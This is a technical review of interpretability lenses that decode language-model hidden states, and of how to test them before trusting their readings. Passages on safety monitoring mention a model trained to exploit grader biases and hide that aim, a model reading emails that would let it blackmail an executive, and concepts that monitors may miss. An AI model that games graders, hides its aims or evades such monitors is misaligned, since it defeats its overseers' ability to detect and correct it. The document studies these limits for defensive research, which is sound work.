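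In a small independent experiment on the Llama version of CODI, a tuned lens trained on the text of 500 school maths problems showed the final answer at latent steps more often than lenses trained on CODI's latent states. The experimenter suggested that latent vectors stay close to the geometry of ordinary text.

The lens's output depended heavily on which latent steps it was trained on. A lens trained on steps 1, 3 and 5 returned only numbers, even at a position before the latent reasoning started. One trained on steps 2, 4 and 6 returned many ordinary words and line breaks. A lens trained on all six mostly reproduced the final layer's reading, which the experimenter took as a sign of overfitting.

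There are at least two other explanations. The first is that the latent lenses may have had too little training data. If they used the same 500 problems, they had only 3,000 different latent states to learn from, while each layer's matrix has about 4.2 million entries. The text-trained lens could learn from every token of every problem.

The second is the training target. A tuned lens is trained to reproduce the final layer's reading, so a match isn't by itself evidence of overfitting. At a latent step, the model never uses the distribution that the lens is trained to match. A lens could therefore do well on its training objective and still show the answer less often.

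The main example raises a further doubt, because the experiment treated 10 as the answer to a problem whose correct answer is 24. A team starts with 3 members and recruits 5 more, making 8, and then each current member recruits 2 people, adding 16. The experiment counted the appearance of "10" in the tuned lens's favour, although the plain logit lens showed 8 and 16, the correct intermediate results. If the model wrongly answered 10, the tuned lens did predict its output. Otherwise, 10 may just be a number that the lens tends to output.

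The experiment shows that a text-trained lens can return relevant numbers on latent states, but it is too small to show that training on latent states makes a lens worse. A fairer comparison would give both lenses the same number of states and score them on known intermediate results.

### Which loop should the lens aim at?

Ouro-2.6B passes each token through the same 48 layers four times, for a total of 192 layer applications. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (September 2026) treats each application as a separate layer with its own Jacobian matrix, and fits these matrices on Wikipedia passages using Anthropic's standard recipe.

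The lens therefore covered Ouro's own states in every loop. The first version, which targeted the final state at the end of loop 4, still showed punctuation throughout loops 1 to 3. The researchers then fitted a separate lens for the end of each loop, using the same text and method.

The new lenses revealed content that the first had missed. One prompt began "Fact: The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is". In loop 1, the readings were literal ("boots", "footwear" and "shoe"). From loop 2 onwards, they included "Italy", which is not in the prompt.

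The chain rule helps explain the difference. For a state at layer v and a single prompt,

J(v → final) = J(loop end → final) × J(v → loop end)

Averages over many prompts don't have to follow this rule, but on Ouro they nearly did, with a cosine similarity of 0.94 to 1.00 between the two sides. The first lens was therefore almost the same as a loop-end lens followed by a matrix for the average effect of the remaining loops, and that matrix loses the concept.

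The researchers confirmed this with two middle states in Ouro, one in loop 2 and one in loop 3, both known to represent Italy. The averaged matrix between them did not carry "Italy" across, although a matrix spanning 39 layers did in Qwen3.6-27B, a model without loops. Yet the cosine between the predicted and actual states was higher across Ouro's loop boundary (0.31 to 0.45) than in Qwen (0.19).

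The paper attributes the loss to Ouro's training, which applies the output head at the end of every loop. Each loop has to finish in a state that decodes to words, and the next loop converts that state back into another form. This conversion is nonlinear, so an average derivative can't capture it.

The same training makes the loop ends good targets, because it teaches the unembedding to decode them. Even the plain logit lens works at the end of loop 3, where its top token matches the final output 92% of the time. A useful target must be close enough for the averaged matrix to carry concepts to it, and the unembedding must be able to decode it. In an ordinary transformer, only the last layer is sure to meet the second condition.

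Changing the target also changes what a reading means. A lens aimed at the end of loop 2 shows the words a state makes most likely at that point, though later loops may change them.

#### A model without trained loop ends

Huginn-0125 has two opening layers, a core of four layers that repeats 16 times in this study, and two closing layers. Its training doesn't apply the output head after every repetition. Each lens could read only the one or two repetitions just before its target, so the researchers needed targets throughout the model's depth.

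Those lenses were interchangeable across target repetitions, but only when they started the same distance from their targets. At equal distances, a matrix fitted for a target at repetition 8 had a cosine similarity of 0.9991 with the matching one for repetition 12. When the distances differed by one repetition, the similarity fell to 0.43.

*Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) had already decoded Huginn's states with two lenses that need no fitting, the logit lens and the "coda lens". The coda lens runs a state through the model's two closing layers before the unembedding. According to *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, the two lenses disagreed systematically and gave little evidence of readable step-by-step reasoning. The disagreement may come more from the lenses than from the states, because the closing layers normally receive only the output of the last repetition, and a state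 from partway through the core is unfamiliar input for them.

### Reading images with a text-trained lens

*What do your logits know?* tested three vision-language models on questions such as "Is there a blue sphere in the image?" Its tuned lenses were trained on text from the Pile, and the paper measured their accuracy on other Pile text. It then used the lenses to read the models' states at the position where they are about to write "Yes" or "No". This is a text position, but the states there depend on the image.

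As a check on these states, the researchers added noise to the images and tracked the probability the lens gave "yes" at each layer. As the noise increased, the models switched their answers to "No". The probability of "yes" fell in the last layers, as it should, but often stayed high in the middle layers even under heavy noise. The readings also flipped between "yes" and "no" more often on noisy images, which the researchers interpret as a sign of longer internal deliberation.

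This check shows that the readings respond to the image, but not that they are accurate in the middle layers. The lens may be less reliable on noisy images, or its bias may favour "yes" there. Comparing the lens's reading at each layer with the models' output on image questions would show how much accuracy the lens loses outside the Pile.

The paper's main results concern how much information leaks out of a model, so they depend less on accurate readings. The researchers trained probes to recover details of the image from the lens's scores. On Qwen3-VL-8B, a probe given the scores for "yes" and "no" at every layer identified the colour of the object in question with 62% accuracy, where chance is 12%. With all the spelling variants of "yes" and "no", accuracy rose to 84%, compared with 85% for a probe given the hidden states themselves. This doesn't show that the lens's probabilities are correct,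 because a probe can learn to use distorted scores.

### Fitting a lens on images

*Probing the "Conscious" Mind* fitted Jacobian lenses on images paired with questions and answers. Images usually take up many more positions than text, so an ordinary average would mostly describe image states. The researchers gave image positions, text positions and the prompt's formatting equal weight:

J = (J_image + J_text + J_format) / 3

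They counted only effects on the final states at text positions, since the model generates no text at image positions. They also fitted a lens for the vision encoder, the network that processes the image before the language model receives it.

Unlike the Pile study, this study tested its lens on states with known contents. It used 100 questions with one-word answers and read Qwen3-VL-8B's state just before the answer. The model received the relevant image, a blank image with a sentence that named the answer, both the relevant image and the sentence, or neither. The image and the sentence each made the answer rank higher.

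The blank images matter because the wording of a question can suggest its answer. For one question about a skateboarding move, "grind" ranked ninth without the photograph or the sentence, and first with either. A score based on the top ten words would have counted "grind" as read from the image, even though the question alone put it in the top ten.

States at the image positions were much harder to read. The researchers showed the model 128 photographs of objects, without a question, and decoded the average of its image states at a late layer. The object's name reached the top ten for only 0.8% of the photographs. Words such as "photo" and "image" ranked highly for almost all of them.

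Image states apparently share a large component that has nothing to do with the object. If μ is the average state over many ordinary photographs and u is a token's row in the unembedding, then before normalisation the token's score is

u · J h = u · J μ + u · J (h − μ)

The first term is the same for every photograph. Suppose the picture shows a bicycle, and the first term adds 30 to the score for "photo" and 10 to the score for "bicycle", while the second adds 0 and 8. "Photo" then ranks first, with 30 against 18. Subtracting μ before applying the lens removes the first term, which leaves scores of 0 and 8, so "bicycle" ranks first.

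With this subtraction, the share of photographs with the object's name in the top ten rose from 0.8% to 69.5%. The photographs and the matrix were the same, so the names had already been recoverable. Fitting the lens on images was not enough to make it work on image states.

The correction doesn't suit every method of reading an image. Subtracting the average reduced success from 6.3% to 1.6% for a method that decodes each position separately and keeps every token's highest score.

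They also tested whether the model uses what the lens finds. When shown a Canadian flag and asked for the country's capital, the model answered "Ottawa". Swapping the directions for the words "Canada" and "Australia" didn't change the answer. Replacing a broader set, up to 25 directions per country, changed it to "Canberra". The state evidently represents the country through more than its name, and a list of single words can show only part of that representation.

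The two studies don't show how much fitting on images helps, because they used different kinds of lens and read mostly different states. A direct test would fit one lens on text and another of the same kind on image questions, then compare them on images with known contents.

### Is the concept absent or unreadable?

A lens's failure to find a concept doesn't show that the concept is absent unless there is evidence that the lens can find it in comparable states that do contain it. If another method finds the concept in the same states, the lens has missed it.

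An experiment on Huginn comes close to this. The model receives its encoded prompt again at every repetition. Partway through, the researchers replaced this input with the encoding of a prompt that differed by one word. The old answer dropped down the lens's ranking within about two repetitions, and the new one rose almost to the top within about four. The model's output changed to the new answer in all 30 configurations. Since the lens could read answers at those depths, the old answer's low ranking is good evidence that it was no longer present in the model's state.

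Without such a check, a fault in the lens can be mistaken for a property of the model. With only four targets across Huginn's depth, the lenses found none of the words on one prompt at 32 of the model's 67 layers, and content seemed to build up gradually. Both effects disappeared when every repetition had a target. Huginn's code can also run its repetitions without recording derivatives, which makes every Jacobian through them exactly zero without raising an error.

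Interventions can mislead in the same way. Removing a single concept's direction from Ouro's second loop left all 42 correct answers unchanged, but removing the ten directions that best described each state left only 6 unchanged. The first test alone might have suggested that the loop's content didn't matter. Later loops could apparently rebuild one missing concept from the rest, but not all ten.

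## What does a lens leave unread, even on the model it was fitted for?

A lens reads only part of what a model holds, even on ordinary text and in the model it was fitted for. Its coverage consists of the layers, positions and concepts for which someone has shown that it reads that model correctly, and the share of the hidden state that its words account for.

The field has no standard definition of "coverage". Gong and colleagues use it for the share of test prompts on which their method proposes the right concept as a candidate, while He and colleagues use it for a reconstruction score. Coverage figures from different papers can therefore measure unrelated things.

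### Layers

In Claude Sonnet 4.5, Jacobian-lens readings are informative from about 38% to 92% of the way through the network. Gurnee and colleagues located this range with several statistics that change at similar depths. One is excess kurtosis, which is high when a few tokens score far above the rest and near zero when the scores look like random noise. It stays near zero through the first third of the layers. Another, how often the top token recurs at nearby positions, is close to chance in the early layers, high in the middle and low again at the end.

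In the last few layers, the next token replaces the intermediate concepts in the lens's readings. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 had to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence that contained "crookedly". Partway through that word, the lens ranked "orange" first over a range of layers, then ranked "edly", the rest of the word, first in later layers. The late readings match the output, but they don't show the fruit. The boundary between the middle and last layers isn't exact, since next-token predictions sometimes appear in the middle layers too. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they drew it partly after the fact.

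There are two possible explanations for the noise in the early layers. These layers may hold no concepts that the model could put into words, because it is still doing low-level work such as parsing. Or they may hold such concepts in a form the lens can't read, because a single averaged matrix has to stand in for almost the whole network. The second explanation fits the measurements by Yan and colleagues, in which both sources of error grow with distance from the output.

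An experiment that doesn't rely on the lens gives some support to the first. Gurnee and colleagues took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" and filled the gap with a blend of two countries' input vectors. They then measured where the hidden state lay on the line between the states for the two unblended countries. In early layers, its position followed the proportions of the blend. From about layer 38, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly when the proportions crossed a threshold. Something in the model therefore changes at about the depth where the readings become clear. But choosing between two countries is different from representing a country at all, and the lens began to show unblended countries after only a few layers.

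*R-lens* supports the second explanation. On the misspelled word "aganst", the R-lens ranks "against" first at layer 4, while the ordinary Jacobian lens doesn't show it at that position in any layer. In a prompt that mentions Albert Einstein, the R-lens ranks "physicists" in its top ten from around layer 6 to layer 17, and the Jacobian lens misses it.

The post also describes probes trained to distinguish ten concepts of the same kind, such as ten famous athletes, and reports the earliest layer at which they were at least 99% accurate. The R-lens's readings usually came closer to that layer than the Jacobian lens's did. This is a loose standard, because a probe might identify an athlete from the name alone, before the model has retrieved the sport. The R-lens may also supply some links itself. Still, the Jacobian lens probably causes at least part of the early noise. Nobody has established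 how much of the first third of the layers would remain unreadable with a perfect lens.

The useful range has to be found separately for each model, as Gong and colleagues did for all five of theirs before testing.

### Positions

Even in the readable layers, a concept may appear at one token and not at the next. Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to copy the "crookedly" sentence while thinking about citrus fruits and working out 3² − 2. In their example, the fruit appeared at "ook", and the answer, 7, appeared at "on", the next word. Across trials, when one task's content was in the top ten at a token, the other's was also there only 9% of the time, compared with 29% in a control that combined readings from separate prompts. Someone who read a single token would usually see at most one of the tasks.

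Similarly, as the model read a list of 80 unrelated words, the lens's top 25 at any given comma included only about six of the words read so far, counting every layer in the useful range. A single layer's top 25 included only one or two. The model hasn't necessarily lost the others, because attention can retrieve information from earlier positions. A word missing from the reading at the end of a prompt may be stored at one of those positions.

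At some positions, the top words make no sense to a human reader. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether these words reflect noise in the lens, concepts without a one-token name, or real content that nobody has recognised. They have not measured how common such readings are.

### Concepts without a token of their own

A lens produces one score per vocabulary token, so it has no entry for a concept that takes several tokens to write. While Sonnet 4.5 reads emails that would let it blackmail an executive, the Jacobian lens shows "black". When a question requires the model to think of photosynthesis, the closest reading is "phot". A person has to guess the rest, and "black" could also begin "black hole" or "black coffee". Adding up the directions for a phrase's tokens doesn't solve the problem because, as Gong and colleagues point out, "black hole" and "hole black" would get the same direction.

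Gurnee and colleagues tested the Jacobian lens on 126 questions whose intermediate concepts were one to four tokens long. One-token concepts often appeared in the lens's top ten, but its success rate fell sharply as the concepts got longer. Averaging the scores of a word's tokens didn't help. Swapping concepts to change the model's answer also worked much less well for longer words.

Some concepts may not correspond simply to tokens. Many models represent each digit of a number as a separate token, but Nanda thinks a model working with twenty-two probably has a single direction for that number. A lens reading also leaves out the relations between concepts. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show that the eight refers to the legs.

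### The template lens and the oracle lens

Gurnee and colleagues built two extensions for longer concepts. The template lens starts from a list of about 12,700 common words. For each word w, Claude writes short passages that stop just before w would naturally appear, without using it earlier. The researchers run the model on these passages and average its final hidden states to get μ_w. The word's direction, or template, is

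t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ_w − μ)

where μ is the average state over the whole set of passages, Σ is their covariance matrix and λ is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable. Subtracting μ removes what all the passages have in common. Multiplying by the inverse covariance gives less weight to coordinates that vary a lot for unrelated reasons. Suppose the passages for "blackmail" differ from the average by 10 in a coordinate with variance 100, and by 2 in an uncorrelated coordinate with variance 1. Ignoring λ, the template is (0.1, 2), so the second coordinate gets 20 times the weight of the first. To read a hidden state, one takes its dot product with each template and ranks the words.

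If hidden states were Gaussian, the identity that connects Jacobians with regression would apply here too, and the calculation would give roughly the average effect of the state on the probability of writing w. This is close to what the Jacobian lens measures for single tokens.

The template lens does read "blackmail" and "photosynthesis" as whole words, and its success rate is about the same for words of one to four tokens. Its directions also affect the model's answers. Swapping Tchaikovsky's template with Beethoven's changes the model's answer about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from "Russian" to "German". Swapping the directions of the names' first tokens doesn't have this effect.

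The method has some of the tuned lens's faults, because it too is fitted to predict what comes next. In early layers it sometimes skips the intermediate concept and shows the answer. Some words rank highly on many transcripts without apparent relevance, and the researchers removed them from the list. In the final layer, where the next word should be easy to read, the lens ranked that word in its top ten only 67% of the time. Each word on the list requires a few hundred runs of the model, and the lens can't find anything that isn't on the list.

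The oracle lens does not need a list. The researchers first train an auxiliary model to convert any phrase into a template, then freeze it. A second model, the oracle, receives a hidden state and proposes several phrases. Reinforcement learning rewards the oracle when a nonnegative weighted sum of the phrases' templates comes close to the original state.

On Claude Haiku 4.5, the oracle produced "blackmail him by revealing" at an innocuous word in an email's sign-off, and "this dosage be toxic and that's dangerous!" after a user reported a dangerous dose of a painkiller. These phrases show how concepts are related, which a list of single words can't do. At most positions, however, the phrases are just likely continuations of the text. Those that comment on the situation tend to appear at boundaries such as full stops and line breaks.

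The trained oracle accounted for 31% of the variance on average, after rescaling the coordinates as in the template formula, so its phrases still leave out most of the state. Because a language model writes the phrases, they may also include details that aren't in the state. Gurnee and colleagues expect this to happen less than with natural language autoencoders, whose two models train together and can adapt to each other's invented details. The main drawback is computing time. Gong and colleagues estimate that preparing an oracle lens for one layer takes 2,000 to 4,000 hours on an A100 graphics card, compared with 20 to 30 hours and up to $2,000 in fees for a template lens.

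### Using the model to complete the phrase

Gong and colleagues' own method, Concept Lens, needs less compute because it relies on the model's ability to complete a fragment. It takes tokens such as "black" from the Jacobian lens's ranking and has the same model complete them in the context of the original prompt, producing a list of candidates.

To score a candidate phrase, the method puts it into a fixed instruction to remember the concept, followed by the sentence "The capital of France is Paris." It subtracts the usual values from the hidden states at selected positions in that sentence, then averages the results to get a direction for the whole phrase. It compares this direction with the hidden state being read and ranks the phrase alongside ordinary tokens.

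To check the scoring, the researchers took words that are normally single tokens and split them, for example "airport" into "air" and "port". The method matched the resulting direction to the original word's direction, from among 500, in at least 98% of cases. Averaging the directions of the two fragments gave the correct match in at most 67% of cases.

The table shows results for 2,400 prompts whose intermediate concept takes several tokens. The last column gives the success rate when the researchers themselves added the right concept to the candidates.

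| Model | Right concept among the candidates | In the top ten | In the top ten if added by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.2% | 44.3% | 91.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 40.4% | 37.4% | 90.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 41.6% | 31.5% | 98.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 30.1% | 23.1% | 80.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 56.4% | 46.5% | 83.3% |

Most failures therefore happen because the method's candidates don't include the right phrase. The template lens has the same problem. It averaged 21.7% on these prompts, but even an enlarged list of 38,400 concepts contained only 25.7% of the right answers, so it found most of the answers it could have.

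The model sees the prompt when it proposes candidates, so it could work out the concept then, even if the state under study doesn't contain it. Gong and colleagues kept the candidates fixed and replaced only the state with one from a paired prompt. The ranking moved towards the other prompt's concept, so the scores do depend on the state. But the researchers acknowledge that a question may imply a concept that the model never represents, so some of the misses in the table may not be failures of the lens.

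### How much of the state do the words account for?

A ranking doesn't show how much of a hidden state its words explain. To estimate this, Gurnee and colleagues rebuild the state from a few of the Jacobian lens's token directions:

h ≈ c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + c_k v_k, with every c ≥ 0

An algorithm chooses the k directions and their weights to get as close to h as it can. k must be limited because a vocabulary has many more tokens than a hidden state has numbers, so enough directions could rebuild almost any state, whatever it represented. The toy model has the same problem. Its final state (3, 1) is exactly 3 times the "red" row plus 1 times the "Mars" row, and any other pair of numbers can also be built from two of its three rows. With k = 1, "red" alone accounts for 9 of the state's squared length of 10, or 90%.

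Random directions would also account for some of the state, so they were the baseline. In the useful layers of Sonnet 4.5, about 25 token directions at a time typically improved the fit more than random ones did. Together, these token directions explained at most 10% of the variance beyond the random baseline.

Some of the information a lens leaves unread hardly needs a name. Gurnee and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to split hidden states into features and checked which features lined up with a few token directions. Excluding features that mainly trigger the next token, the share that lined up peaked at about 15%. The features that didn't line up were mostly for grammar and bookkeeping, such as tracking the first digit of a page range in a citation.

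A component of the hidden state can have low variance and still have a large effect on the output if later layers amplify it. In the middle of the network, the next layer's MLP amplified token directions about ten times as strongly as random ones. This figure is approximate because the researchers fed each direction to the MLP on its own, not as part of a full hidden state.

To test the effect directly, the researchers asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They represented each item by the average hidden state for "Tell me about" that item, minus the average for other concepts, and split this vector into a part built from 16 token directions and a remainder. The first part accounted for only 6 to 7% of the variance, but swapping it for another item's moved the new item into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for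 swapping the remainder. When they swapped the remainder while holding the concept's token directions at their original values, the rate fell from 5% to zero.

They rescaled both parts to the same size before swapping them. In the original vector, the remainder is almost four times as long as the part built from token directions, so the 59% and 5% compare the effects of the two parts at equal size, not their natural contributions. The task also favours the lens because the model has to name the item, and the lens's directions come from effects on the model's output. On the two-step questions, where the model uses a concept without naming it, the gap was narrower, at 61% against 28%. The part of the state that the lens can put into words is clearly important for these tasks despite its small size, but the other 90% may still matter for other tasks.

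### What does a missing word show?

A model can use information that never appears in a reading. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages with fixed-width lines and asked it to continue them. The model broke its lines at about the right place, but in one example the lens showed no numbers anywhere in the prompt. When they asked for the line width instead, the model answered "46", and numbers appeared at 20 positions. The model evidently tracked the width both times, but the lens showed it only when they asked for it directly.

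The same is true of grammar. A verb-tense probe with the lens's directions removed responded strongly to past-tense sentences, while "past" stayed far down the lens's ranking.

How much a missing word should change someone's mind depends on how often the lens finds such concepts when they are there. Let p be the probability that the concept is present before anyone looks at the reading, s the share of present concepts that the lens shows, and f the share of absent ones that it shows by mistake. If the word doesn't appear, the probability that the concept is present anyway is

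p(1 − s) / [ p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f) ]

Suppose the prior probability p that a concept is present is 50%, and the lens makes no false reports. If the share s of present concepts that the lens finds is 37%, about the average in the table above, a missing word lowers the probability only to 39%. If s is 95%, the probability falls to 5%. Nobody knows s for most concepts that matter in an audit, so a missing word is weak evidence that the concept is absent.

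One lens can miss a word that another shows. Gurnee and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had trained to exploit the biases of the systems that grade its answers, and to hide this aim. Even on unrelated questions, the Jacobian lens showed "reward" and "bias" among its top 25 words for this model, but showed neither for a normal version. The logit lens, applied at the same positions, showed neither word in the model with the hidden aim. An auditor using only the logit lens could have taken their absence as a sign that the model had no such aim.

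Missing words may also have misled an AI investigator that used the Jacobian lens. Claude Opus 4.6 had replied in Russian to an English message from a distressed user who was drinking vodka, and the investigator had to decide whether the model already represented the user as Russian before it reached the word "vodka". It answered no because it found no Russian-related tokens in the earlier readings. The answer in the key was yes, based on descriptions from a natural language autoencoder. Those descriptions could be wrong, and Nanda isn't sure whether the lens, the investigator's setup or the key was at fault. The investigator also had readings from only one layer, so the missing tokens may have been visible in others.

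For safety monitoring, this makes a lens more useful for flagging possible problems than for ruling them out. A reading takes little compute, so a developer could scan many transcripts for words such as "fake" or "blackmail" and send the matches to a person or a slower tool. Transcripts without matches would still need other checks. Asking the model about its plans might make a hidden concept appear in the readings, as the question about line width did, but those readings would come from the model answering a question rather than carrying out its task.

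Gurnee and colleagues write that they "do not feel comfortable" claiming that such monitoring is sufficient, or that every sophisticated plan must appear in the readings. A plan's central idea may have no single-token name. They also warn that training could reinforce a harmful behaviour until it becomes automatic. The model might then carry it out the way it breaks lines, without any readable sign.

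## How should a lens be tested before its words are interpreted?

How much weight to give a word in a reading depends on how often the lens is right on similar hidden states. Researchers have used most of the seven tests below separately. Running them in order saves work, because the later results mean little if the code or the model is wrong. Writing down the intended claim first, including the layer, position and concept, also helps, because a lens can pass the tests for one claim and fail them for another.

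### 1. Check the code and the model

The lens and the target model must use the same tokenizer and layer numbering, and the code must apply the right normalisation and head. A tester can check the normalisation and head by decoding the target's final hidden state with the target's own normalisation and head, then comparing the result with the model's output logits. In *JLence*, an independent implementation of the Jacobian lens, the difference was exactly zero on four Qwen and Gemma models.

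A test should compare the logits themselves, not just their order. Gemma 2 limits its logits by replacing each value x with 30 × tanh(x/30), which turns 30 into 22.8 and 60 into 28.9. Code that leaves out this step still ranks every token correctly but gives the wrong probabilities.

*JLence* also checks the Jacobian code in three ways. One check is that replacing the fitted matrix with the identity must give the logit lens. Another uses the last layer, where the right answer is known in advance because a final state affects only itself. A text of S tokens has S(S+1)/2 pairs of a position with itself or a later one. The S pairs of a position with itself each contribute the identity matrix and the rest contribute zero, so the average over all pairs must be the identity matrix times 2/(S+1).

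The last check nudges a hidden state by a small amount ε in some direction v, in both directions, and compares the measured effect with the one the matrix predicts:

J v ≈ [ h_final(h + εv) − h_final(h − εv) ] / 2ε

The two sides differed by 0.5 to 2.1%. This check can reveal a matrix that is wrongly all zeros, but it can also fail when the code is correct. On Gemma-2-9B, the difference grew from about 0.5% with ε = 0.1 to 7% with 0.01 and 33% with 0.001, because subtracting two large, nearly equal numbers loses precision. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* used 64-bit numbers for this reason.

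These checks show only that the program computes what it should. The final-layer check doesn't use a fitted matrix, so a lens fitted on a different model of the same width would pass it. For a borrowed lens, the check should use the target's head even if the readings will use the source's, as Dalton's readings did on Olmo-3.

### 2. Measure how unfamiliar the states are

A lens is more likely to fail on states unlike those used to fit it. Three measures compare a target state h with the fitting states at the same layer, which have mean μ and covariance matrix Σ:

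relative norm = ‖h‖ / median norm of the fitting states

D²(h) = (h − μ)ᵀ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (h − μ)

e(h) = ‖(I − PPᵀ)(h − μ)‖² / ‖h − μ‖²

The relative norm is the easiest to compute and often identifies unusual positions, such as the start of a text. A large norm isn't necessarily a problem for the Jacobian lens, because doubling a state doubles J h and the final normalisation removes the difference. The norm matters more for a tuned lens, which adds a fixed bias to the state.

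D is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures each shift against the normal variation in that direction. Suppose two uncorrelated coordinates have standard deviations of 20 and 0.5. A shift of 5 adds about 0.06 to D² in the first coordinate and 100 in the second. If λ is negligible, the average D² over the fitting states is d, the number of coordinates in the hidden state, so D²/d should be near 1 for familiar states. Held-out states from the same source score somewhat higher and are a fairer baseline.

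The reconstruction error e is the share of a state's deviation from the mean that can't be reproduced from the main directions in which the fitting states vary. These directions are the columns of P, which might include enough of them to cover, for example, 95% of the variance. When e is near 1, the state differs from the mean almost entirely in directions along which the fitting states hardly vary.

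*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al.) also defines the distance from a state to the nearest combination of a few token directions. This distance can't replace the other measures, because token directions account for only a small part of even the most ordinary states.

None of these distances measures whether a reading is correct. An unfamiliar state may differ only in directions that the lens ignores, and a familiar one may pass through later layers that fine-tuning has changed. Even a small reconstruction error can change the words substantially. He and colleagues rebuilt the unembedding of Gemma-4-E2B from sparse features. The rebuilt version captured most of the variance in the original's rows but kept the model's top token on only 33% of states.

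A lens may be fitted without some token positions, and its readings at those positions need a separate test. In *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, for example, Nanda reports that his team skipped the first four tokens of each text because their states had high norms.

### 3. Compare each layer with simple baselines

The next test compares the lens's readings with the target model's output on held-out text of the kind the lens will be used on. Tuned Lens (*Training and evaluating lenses*) uses separate validation and test splits of the Pile, which avoids testing a lens on its own training text. But a lens that will be used on transcripts of AI agents should be tested on agent transcripts.

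The lens should be compared with at least three baselines:

- the logit lens, softmax(W_U norm(h_ℓ))
- a bias-only lens, softmax(W_U norm(h_ℓ + b_ℓ)), which adds a fitted vector but has no fitted matrix
- word frequencies, meaning the model's average output distribution p̄, which is the same for every state

Of all predictions that ignore the input, p̄ has the lowest average KL divergence from the model's output. It therefore gives a natural zero point:

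skill = 1 − average KL(p ‖ lens) / average KL(p ‖ p̄)

A skill of 1 means perfect agreement with the output, and 0 means the lens does no better than word frequencies. A tuned lens can do much better than the logit lens and still have a skill near zero. If it only matches the bias-only lens, its matrix contributes nothing. This was nearly the case in the early layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

An average over all positions can also mislead. *Surrogate Fidelity* compared the answers of Llama 3-8B and GPT-4o to true-or-false questions. Across all questions, one model's confidence accounted for 66% of the variance in the other's. When the questions were split by correct answer, this fell to 42% in one group and 35% in the other. Much of the agreement came from both models telling true from false. Similarly, a lens may score well mainly because it predicts common words, so it helps to score common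 and rare next tokens separately.

#### Why output agreement isn't enough

In the toy model, a lens that reads the Mars state as "red" agrees perfectly with the output, so choosing a lens by KL divergence alone would favour this one, even though it doesn't show the intermediate concept.

*JLence* found that in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the logit lens matched the model's own top token at least as often as the Jacobian lens did, but ranked the correct answer to one prompt much lower. The prompt asked for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. The Jacobian lens ranked "France" first at layer 6 and "Paris" between second and fourth at layers 7 to 13, while the logit lens ranked "Paris" between 173rd and 7,962nd in the middle layers.

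A lens meant to show intermediate concepts therefore can't be judged by its score in the middle layers.

### 4. Look for concepts known in advance

A lens's ability to find intermediate concepts should be tested separately, by collecting prompts with a known intermediate concept and measuring pass@k. The prompts should resemble the intended use in subject, format and position. Anthropic's *jacobian-lens* software includes suitable prompt sets, but they may be too hard for a small model.

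Nanda recommends questions that the target model can answer without writing out its reasoning. If the model answers wrongly, it may never have represented the concept, so the lens's failure to show it would be weak evidence against the lens. A correct answer doesn't guarantee that the model represented the concept, because it may have memorised the answer. Asking several questions about the same concept, such as a country's capital, language and currency, makes memorisation a less likely explanation.

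Pass@k counts a success at any layer, so the lens has many chances to succeed by accident. If an irrelevant word had a 2% chance of reaching the top ten at each of 25 layers, and the layers were independent, it would reach the top ten in at least one layer about 40% of the time. Neighbouring layers are similar in real models, so the true figure would be lower. Scoring each layer separately avoids the problem.

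Choosing the layer before looking at the results also helps. *U-Space* (2026), a study of uncertainty in language models, always reads at two-thirds of the model's depth, for example layer 40 of 60.

Small test sets leave a lot of uncertainty. If a lens finds the concept in 24 of 30 prompts, the measured rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 63% to 90%. The result also covers only the kinds of concept tested, so a lens that finds countries and animals may still miss an intention to deceive.

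### 5. Fit the lens again

Refitting shows how much the readings depend on choices made during fitting. The lenses must all read the same hidden states, so that only the lens changes. Let D(A, B) be the share of states on which lenses A and B rank different tokens first. If A and A′ use different samples of one corpus, and B and B′ use different samples of another, then the disagreement due to the corpus is roughly

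D(A, B) − [ D(A, A′) + D(B, B′) ] / 2

He and colleagues' comparison of English and Chinese lenses on Ministral followed this pattern. The same formula works for a borrowed lens if A is fitted on the source model and B on the target.

You can measure sampling noise with little extra compute by fitting one lens on each half of the prompts and then averaging the two. *Inkling J-space lens (n=250, all-layer)* does this with 125 prompts in each half and publishes both lenses along with the average. If the prompts are independent, the average's error is typically half the distance between the two lenses. Ostrow and colleagues also used a split-half check on their Jacobians.

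Some programs instead stop fitting when the average matrix stops changing much. Miru Tracer, a tool for inspecting how models generate text, stops once the average relative change over ten prompts falls below 0.002. This happened after 376 prompts for Qwen3-0.6B. But the change can be much smaller than the remaining error. If X_n is the matrix from prompt n, the running average is

J_n = J_(n−1) + (X_n − J_(n−1)) / n

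Each new prompt therefore changes the average by an amount that shrinks like 1/n, while the sampling error shrinks only like 1/√n. This sampling error is about √n times the latest change, or roughly 4% of the matrix's size here. Miru Tracer's documentation warns that convergence doesn't prove the readings are correct.

A lens's noise should be measured at each layer. According to the notes for *olmo-3-7b-jlens*, a planned set of lenses for Olmo-3, early layers can remain noisy after 1,000 prompts even when late layers have settled.

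The most informative refit of a borrowed lens uses the target itself, and it may take less computation than expected. *JLence* computed all the matrices for a 7-billion-parameter model in about 13 minutes on a laptop, using a small corpus. Nanda's team used four prompts to fit a lens for a 397-billion-parameter model, which took about an hour on eight H200 graphics cards. Such small fits are noisy, but they can reveal a large mismatch. Agreement between refits shows only that the lens is stable, because a lens can make the same mistake every time.

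### 6. Try readings that should fail

A lens should show a concept more often in readings for questions that involve it than in readings for other questions. The simplest control keeps the readings and shuffles the concepts. For example, we search the reading for a question about Mars for "Venus", the concept from another question. The success rate on these mismatched pairs estimates how often the lens shows a related word by chance.

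Shuffling the labels is especially useful when the chance level isn't obvious. He et al. used features of the unembedding to tell which sense an ambiguous word had in a text. On Qwen3.5-2B, their method scored 89.9%, compared with 40.8% when they shuffled the labels used to choose the features.

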